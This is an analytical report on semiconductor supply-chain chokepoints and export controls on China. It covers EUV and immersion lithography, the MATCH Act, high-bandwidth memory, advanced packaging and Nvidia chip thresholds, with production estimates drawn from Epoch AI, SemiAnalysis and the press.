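The Dutch government imposed the first control on EUV by not renewing a licence. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML had an EUV machine ready for a Chinese customer. Washington had no legal power to stop the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, whose government also saw an American intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. This account comes from Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that favours bargaining with allies over legislation.

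In October 2022 the United States restricted the supply of equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. The rules also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping such factories, which led American toolmakers to withdraw engineers from them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, covering a range of Japanese tools and ASML's best immersion machines. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for two older immersion models that the United States had been controlling.

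These rules still allowed China to buy a lot of equipment. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. According to one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice the total for late 2023. CSIS's sources also said that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools after promising to make only less advanced chips, and that the equipment then reached SMIC. Such promises are hard to enforce because the same tools can make both advanced and less advanced chips.

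In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close such gaps. The House and Senate versions differ:

- The original House bill covered every immersion DUV machine. The version that passed committee by 36 votes to 8 instead tells agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as DUV light sources, and press allies to control it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.
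- The Senate version still covers all immersion machines, according to Amuse on X. It gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable rules, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, if diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must impose American restrictions on foreign suppliers.

A ban on servicing would also affect machines already in China, because they need repairs, parts and software updates. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports a claim that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without servicing. If that is right, a servicing ban could reduce Chinese output faster than a ban on new machines. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that the Senate proposal would have required a licence for servicing at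 designated factories, with a policy of refusing it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the text congressional leaders later agreed on requires American permission but drops the outright ban. The later text would allow more servicing than the Senate proposal only if officials sometimes grant permission.

By early December 2026 those leaders had approved attaching the bill to the annual defense act, which nearly always passes, but the bill was not yet law. The Netherlands had rejected it, and the European Commission had called on Congress to scrap it. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters.

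### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

One way the United States can control exports of foreign-made machines is through their American parts. American export law covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for sales to China. Under this rule, a $150 million machine could contain up to $37.5 million of such content without being covered. The EUV machine whose sale Pompeo wanted to stop was below the threshold. The Commerce Department can lower the threshold, and in 2023 it chose zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so any controlled American content brought them under the law.

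The foreign direct product rule is broader because it can cover a product with no American parts. It applies to products that come directly from listed American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020. Because TSMC's factories ran on American tools, TSMC then needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. Until then, Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and the only one using its first EUV process. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

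The Commerce Department cannot cancel a Dutch licence or send inspectors into a Dutch factory without permission. Foreign companies comply with its rules because they need American components and customers and want to avoid penalties. ASML, for example, gets its light sources from Cymer's plant in San Diego. This leverage is strong for now, but each use gives foreign companies a reason to replace American parts. The United States has usually preferred an agreement with the Dutch, and the MATCH Act would make it harder to accept a partial one.

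### What China makes without EUV

Estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ by a factor of two or more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts China's current production at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had forecast capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at SMIC alone by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called its forecast conservative. The difference between capacity and actual output seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, reportedly expects to add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

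Even the low estimate looks like plenty for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and at 40% yield 56 of them work:

2.14 million dies ÷ 56 per wafer ≈ 38,000 wafers a year, or about 3,200 a month

That estimate leaves out the older 910C chips, losses after fabrication, phone chips and chips for other AI companies, so the real demand on SMIC is higher. Still, a shortage of lithography machines probably isn't the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make this year. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit.

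The lack of EUV mainly limits the performance of each chip. SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei's best Ascend chip has about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures are based on theoretical speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice.

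Further progress with DUV looks slow. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Epoch AI is a little more optimistic and expects SMIC's next process to increase density by about 20%. It also expects TSMC to improve and keep roughly a twofold lead through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by using bigger packages and stacking layers of logic, but the first stacked Ascend chip is not due until 2030.

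### Chinese lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026 and was moving toward limited commercial use by July, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). But the flagship machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. If so, its makers got the lenses indirectly and may struggle to get enough for volume production. Optics would then be a better point of control than finished machines.

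The evidence on EUV is thinner. Press reports in December 2025 described a complete prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date. The same month, a startup called Langdao Silex, or Landau Flint in some reports, showed a prototype light source in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that a team from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2024 and that its investors include SMIC's investment arm.

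The company says that the source produces more than 15 watts and has run for over 100 hours, but it did not switch the source on at the fair. The 15 watts also seems to have been measured at the plasma, while ASML measures its 250 watts after the collecting mirror, where less light remains, so comparing the two figures probably understates the gap. Staff at the stand expected commercial production to take another three to five years, and a factory would still need the mirrors, the stages that position the wafer and the rest of the machine. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. That seems reasonable given ASML's slow progress, although Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the design works.

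### Do the controls buy time or speed up replacement?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on immersion machines might slow China but would push it to develop its own tools faster. ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, so he has an obvious interest in opposing the limits. The Hindustan Times article makes a similar case. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, by Bernstein's count. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. And if ASML could no longer service its machines, a Chinese competitor might hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

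SMIC has benefited from customers who have no other supplier. In 2026 it had its first $3 billion quarter and raised its prices. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes both mostly to export controls. But SMIC's co-chief executive said that the extra demand came largely from chips other than CPUs and GPUs, many of which were in short supply everywhere, so the controls probably explain less of the boom than the article suggests.

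The other problem with the acceleration argument is that China wanted independence anyway. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, recount that its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, four years before the United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies. In the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites observers who say that China will keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, the controls have done little to cause this shift, and it would largely continue without them.

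Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would build its own EUV machines by 2040 if it could keep buying from ASML, and by 2032 if it couldn't. The controls would then deny China EUV chips until 2032, but the Netherlands and the United States would lose the eight years of leverage after that. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much AI systems trained before 2032 matter compared with later ones. Someone who expects the most consequential training runs within a few years should accept it, while someone who expects slow progress over decades might not.

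Comparing types of equipment would give better evidence of whether the controls have sped up Chinese toolmaking. If Chinese toolmakers have gained share much faster in controlled types than in those China can still import freely, the controls are a likely cause. Equal gains in both would suggest that Beijing's industrial policy was the main cause. For lithography, it would be useful to know how many wafers per month Chinese machines print in commercial factories, at what yield, and whether they rely on smuggled optics. A first Chinese EUV chip well before 2030 would count heavily against the claim that the controls delay China by years. If the density gap is still twofold in 2030, the claim will look sound.

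For now, the case for the EUV ban seems much stronger than the case for banning all immersion machines. China has no working substitute for EUV, and its chips are visibly worse without it, but it already has hundreds of immersion machines and has started to build its own. A wider ban would also harm ordinary electronics, because China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household devices.

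### What an authority can do with machines and factories

A government that controls EUV exports can decide which countries and companies get to make leading-edge chips. The machines are easy to track because ASML ships only a few dozen a year, and installs and services each one. The government can also refuse a machine to one buyer without interfering with deliveries to others. But export licences work slowly and imprecisely against a factory that already has machines.

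Factories offer finer control because TSMC receives each customer's design and knows how many wafers it prints. A regulator with access to TSMC's records could calculate the maximum supply of new AI chips. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, so 10,000 wafers can yield at most about 600,000 dies. The regulator could also tell TSMC to refuse a particular customer or any design above some level of performance. Taiwan could order this directly, and the United States could do so through the foreign direct product rule.

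Controls on chip factories are weakest at identifying the customer, because a factory that counts its output exactly can still sell to a front company. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found processor dies made by TSMC, years after the 2020 rule had cut Huawei off. Epoch AI also says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of wafers in 2024 and 2025.

Factory records do not show where a chip goes after it leaves or what its owner does with it. Even if TSMC stopped production completely, the chips already in data centers would keep running.

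## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

Huawei has a worse shortage of memory than of processors, largely because US rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since the end of 2024. Nvidia and Google are also short of HBM and advanced packaging, but only because demand has outgrown capacity. These two kinds of scarcity give governments different amounts of control.

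### Why the processor waits

To write one token, a chip has to read every active parameter of the model from memory, which for DeepSeek-V3 means 37 gigabytes at one byte each. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. Epoch AI gives their speeds as 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT, which has HBM, and 1.6 for the 950PR, which probably has a cheaper type. Reading the parameters once takes:

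950DT: 37 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s ≈ 9 milliseconds

950PR: 37 GB ÷ 1,600 GB/s ≈ 23 milliseconds

The arithmetic for that token would take either version less than a tenth of a millisecond at its theoretical 8-bit speed. With a single user, then, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time even with HBM. (The whole of V3 would need several chips, but dividing it among them doesn't change the ratio.)

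Operators reduce the waste by handling many requests together, so that the chip does more calculations with each parameter it reads from memory. Pre-training already gets this benefit because it processes large batches of text at once. Slow memory is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, where the model must write out its attempts.

### Stacking the memory and joining it to the processor

High-bandwidth memory starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, thins the wafers to tens of micrometres and cuts them into dies. It then stacks eight or more dies and connects them with tiny solder bumps. Each stack has at least 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for a standard memory module.

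One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 98% of layers survive assembly, about 85% of eight-layer stacks (0.98^8) and 78% of twelve-layer stacks (0.98^12) work. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that these assembly problems now limit HBM more than the memory cells do.

A circuit board cannot carry the many fine wires needed between the processor and the HBM, so both sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The factory then mounts this assembly on a base called a substrate, hence the name CoWoS, or "chip on wafer on substrate". A fault at this stage can waste a good processor and all the memory beside it.

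Packages are also growing. A single processor die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large dies and eight HBM stacks. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 15 of the smaller packages but only about 6 of the larger ones, even ignoring waste at the edge. TSMC could therefore double the number of wafers it can package and still produce fewer chips at the larger size than it had at the smaller one, although each would contain more silicon.

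### The memory market

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier the shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. The market's concentration index is now about 3,900, down from the 4,174 that Akimitsu calculated from older shares. Samsung's share more than doubled in a year, so customers can evidently move between suppliers, but they have only these three to choose from. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together earn more than four fifths of the revenue.

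HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers, and all DRAM is scarce. Total DRAM revenue roughly doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4% in the third quarter, so most of the revenue increase came from higher prices.

ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that the average price of HBM in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than a year before, while ordinary DRAM became much more expensive. The lower price isn't good evidence that HBM is plentiful, because if a manufacturer can earn almost as much from memory that needs no stacking, it has less reason to convert production to HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027. Even Nvidia, which buys about half of the world's HBM,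 is trying to use less. Early reports said its Rubin Ultra chip would have a terabyte of memory, but according to Epoch AI the company is now exploring versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

Counterpoint Research expects the main new memory factories to start production only in 2028, according to IT之家's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Reuters reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, because customers who expect a long shortage will sign long contracts.

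### The packaging market

TSMC's share of advanced packaging is falling slightly from the 90% that Akimitsu used. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers that ship in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years. DIGITIMES puts average demand in 2027 at 180,000 wafers a month. If the capacity figures describe the end of each year and growth is steady, both pairs imply average capacity of only about 165,000 over 2027, so a fairly small shortage would continue.

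TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC is considering a price increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware, and now waits up to eight months for equipment that used to take three to six. Testing is another constraint, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor.

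Customers have started to turn to TSMC's competitors for advanced packaging. Amazon plans to use Intel's EMIB technology for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are also expanding, mainly to package server processors for AMD and Nvidia. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. These volumes are small compared with TSMC's, but they still give TSMC some competition in packaging, while ASML has none in EUV lithography.

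### The December 2024 control on HBM

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send HBM to China. The rule sets its threshold by "memory bandwidth density", the speed of a stack divided by its area, and covers anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM2E stack, a type introduced around 2020, moves roughly 460 gigabytes per second and occupies about 110 square millimetres:

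460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2

HBM2E is at about twice the threshold, so by this calculation the rule covers it, although SemiAnalysis describes the rule as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E. Chinese companies' rush to stockpile HBM2E also suggests that it is covered. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to HBM made in Korea.

Sellers had until 31 December to comply, and the press had been predicting the rule for months. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so those 7 million could have supplied 875,000 chips, more than the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips of all types that Huawei made that year.

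More HBM reached China after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleges that two companies sent it there attached to non-functional chips, and thinks this route closed once the scheme became public. Epoch AI still allows for some smuggling in 2026, based on unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors, but calls its estimate highly speculative.

A January 2025 Commerce Department rule gave packaging companies a formal role in enforcement. It presumes that an advanced processor from a contract factory is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from a trusted designer or a qualified packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for chips without HBM. The rule makes it harder to evade the controls through a front company, because the packager can see whether the finished chip has HBM.

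During trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls. According to SemiAnalysis, China did not ask for more lithography machines or better access to TSMC. This suggests that Chinese officials also considered memory the tightest limit.

### How many Ascend chips the memory allows

An Ascend 910C contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so Huawei's maximum output is the smaller of two numbers:

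910C chips = min(dies ÷ 2, stacks ÷ 8)

SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that there would be enough dies for more than 5 million chips in 2026, but that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 chips. Memory is still the tighter limit under a more cautious estimate of die supply. If Huawei's AI chips received 10,000 wafers a month, half of the low estimate for China's advanced production, and each wafer yielded the 56 good dies assumed earlier for the smaller Ascend 950, Huawei would have enough dies for about 3.4 million chips a year.

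Two other estimates start from Chinese memory production. Epoch AI models output at CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* covers all Chinese manufacturers.

| Estimate for 2026 | AI chips that Chinese HBM could supply | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 | 2 million stacks, eight per chip |
| Epoch AI | about 240,000 | Four larger stacks per chip; Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output |
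| AI Frontiers | about 600,000 | 7 million "dies", 70% yield, eight stacks per chip |

The first two estimates agree less than they appear to. Epoch AI's figure requires only about a million working stacks in finished chips, because each 950DT needs half as many as a 910C. Epoch AI also treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. These two timing assumptions reduce its estimate by a factor of four.

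The AI Frontiers figure works only if its "dies" are complete stacks, since 7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 is about 610,000. If they are single layers, eight to a stack, the same memory would supply fewer than 80,000 chips. Even 600,000 is far below the 3.4 million chips that the supply of logic dies would allow, so HBM is clearly the binding input in 2026.

Huawei will still make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, by Epoch AI's estimate, because it has found other memory:

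- 750,000 950PRs, which do without HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs, with HBM smuggled in 2026

Huawei's 950PR chip complicates the case for the control. SemiAnalysis had predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026, and it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together in that stage, so slow memory matters less. The control has therefore limited the uses of many of Huawei's chips more than the number it can make.

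Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, the chips it produced would provide around 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028 would raise that to about 11%, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

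### CXMT's own HBM

At the start of 2026, CXMT was still in the early stages of verifying its HBM, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). TrendForce has since cited press reports that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, which accounts for most HBM revenue today, and plans a large expansion in 2027. The Chinese chip designers Cambricon and T-Head are reportedly testing CXMT's HBM3E. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are meanwhile moving to the next generation, HBM4.

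SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that, with this expansion and better yields, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Huawei's supply from China. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly as much of the gap between the two companies as its shortage of HBM.

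CXMT can afford to expand. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier, with a gross margin of nearly 90%. But those profits come from the general DRAM shortage, which also gives CXMT a commercial reason to keep making ordinary memory, so Beijing may have to push it to choose HBM.

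Controls on the equipment used to make HBM have gaps. Epoch AI lists the American company Lam Research's tools for etching HBM's vertical holes as controlled, but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. SemiAnalysis adds that the Chinese memory maker CXMT can use older bonding machines at lower speed without raising its costs much. In September 2025, CXMT was not on the American list of restricted entities. A government that wanted to delay Chinese HBM would need Japan's help more than South Korea's.

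### Bottleneck or chokepoint

A bottleneck is a step with too little capacity, which limits everyone's output until somebody invests in more, whereas a chokepoint lets someone choose who gets supplied. If capacity doubled overnight, Nvidia could buy more HBM and CoWoS packaging, which would resolve most of its supply complaints. Huawei would still be unable to buy Korean HBM legally.

HBM is a bottleneck for American developers and a chokepoint for Chinese ones. It is also fairly easy to deny selectively. Most of it goes into AI chips, so a ban would do little harm to makers of phones or cars, unlike a ban on silicon wafers or older lithography machines.

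TSMC's CoWoS packaging is mainly a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint. China has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of the country's relative strengths. Losing TSMC's packaging would therefore hurt Google or Amazon more than Huawei. But because capacity is scarce, TSMC has to decide whose orders to fill, which gives it some of the power of a chokepoint. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple receive most of TSMC's advanced capacity. A government with authority over TSMC could influence how it allocates that capacity, although this power will weaken as Intel, ASE and Amkor add capacity of their own.

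The shortage also makes HBM suppliers more willing to comply with export controls. SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold so much HBM to China in 2024 because it had failed to win Western AI chip designers as customers. Samsung now has a third of the market and buyers competing for its output, so it loses much less revenue by refusing a Chinese order. A glut would make those orders tempting again. The shortage gives smugglers more reason to break the rules, however, because they can charge higher prices.

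South Korea has the most direct authority over HBM. It could license exports by Samsung and SK Hynix under its own law, whether or not the companies used American tools. But both companies have memory factories in China, which exposes them to Chinese retaliation. The United States can regulate Micron directly and the Korean companies through the foreign direct product rule. If South Korea refused to cooperate, the United States would have trouble checking where the HBM stacks went.

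Taiwan has the equivalent authority over TSMC's packaging, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. Taiwan also has influence over some chips made elsewhere, because wafers from TSMC's Arizona factory may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026).

Packaging is a weak chokepoint, but it may be useful for monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to a monitored data center. It argues that this is feasible because so few companies make HBM or do advanced packaging, and that governments could halt production as a last resort. An inspector could also compare the memory makers' shipping records with the packager's production records. A million Blackwell chips need 8 million HBM stacks, so if the memory makers had shipped 10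 million for them, the packager would have to show whether the other 2 million were in storage, scrapped or diverted. This comparison would require access to commercial records in South Korea and Taiwan, and it would miss any chip that a Chinese company packaged with Chinese memory.

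## Finished AI chips

A finished AI chip is the first product in the supply chain that goes to someone who might train a model with it. A government that licenses chip sales can therefore single out one user, which is much harder with lithography machines or memory. The United States has tried to restrict Chinese developers this way since October 2022. Nvidia twice designed chips that fit within the American limits. In 2025 and 2026, American officials approved the sale of almost 900,000 chips well above those limits, but most seem never to have reached China.

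### Who makes the chips and who holds them

Nvidia's designs provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's TPUs are the main alternative. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 and gets about three quarters of that from TPUs, so its TPUs make up roughly 19% of the world total. Those two shares alone put the concentration index for AI chips at about 4,800, somewhat higher than for high-bandwidth memory. Most of the remaining capacity comes from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft also design chips for themselves but make far fewer.

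Google can train a frontier model without buying anything from Nvidia, so a government that controlled only Nvidia's sales would have little leverage over Google. Authority over TSMC would give a government leverage over both companies, because TSMC makes the chips for both.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. They rent a lot of it to others. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. (A chip half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic counts as half an H100-equivalent.) A regulator could learn from the five companies where most of the world's compute is, but would need their customer records to find out who was training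 models on it.

China's share of the world's AI chips depends heavily on how they are counted. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million chips and the United States 14.3 million at the end of 2025, which would give China about a quarter of the two countries' total. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, while CSIS counts every chip equally, whatever its performance. CSIS's total for China includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. An H20 is equivalent to only about 0.15 of an H100, so 1.9 million H20s would equal fewer than 300,000 H100s. CSIS also assumed that planned deliveries would go ahead, and it left out smuggled chips.

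### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS describes their purpose as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. To decide which chips need a licence, it uses a measure now known as total processing performance (TPP):

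TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. CSIS counts 790,000 of them in China, which companies such as Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance bought before the rules changed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and had to work around the slower links.

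In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. A weaker chip could also need one if its performance per square millimetre was high enough, a rule meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules. After the rules changed, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20.

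| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but kept its high-bandwidth memory, which made it good at inference. In April 2025 the US government started to require licences for the H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government allowed sales again in July. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House panel on China, complained in a letter that month that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, especially in memory, according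 to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

Chip designers can design to a published threshold, and each version of the rule left out something that mattered to users. Moolenaar instead proposed a moving standard, under which American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than those it can make in volume. This would tie the limit to how much a sale adds to China's capabilities, but officials would need to know what Chinese factories can produce, which is uncertain.

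### Worldwide caps and the return of the H200

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which capped how much compute most countries could import (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime it made separate deals, including one that provided for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supports such partnerships if they come with security measures, because heavy restrictions could push other countries toward suppliers outside American control.

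In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so its TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the main conditions:

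- shipments to China could not exceed half of the quantity sold to American customers for use at home
- exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers
- chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff

Exporters also had to identify remote users in certain countries, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). In principle, the government could now choose the buyer, limit the quantity and collect a share of the price.

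Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved total.

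Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that in May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200 chips but none had received a delivery, and some had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

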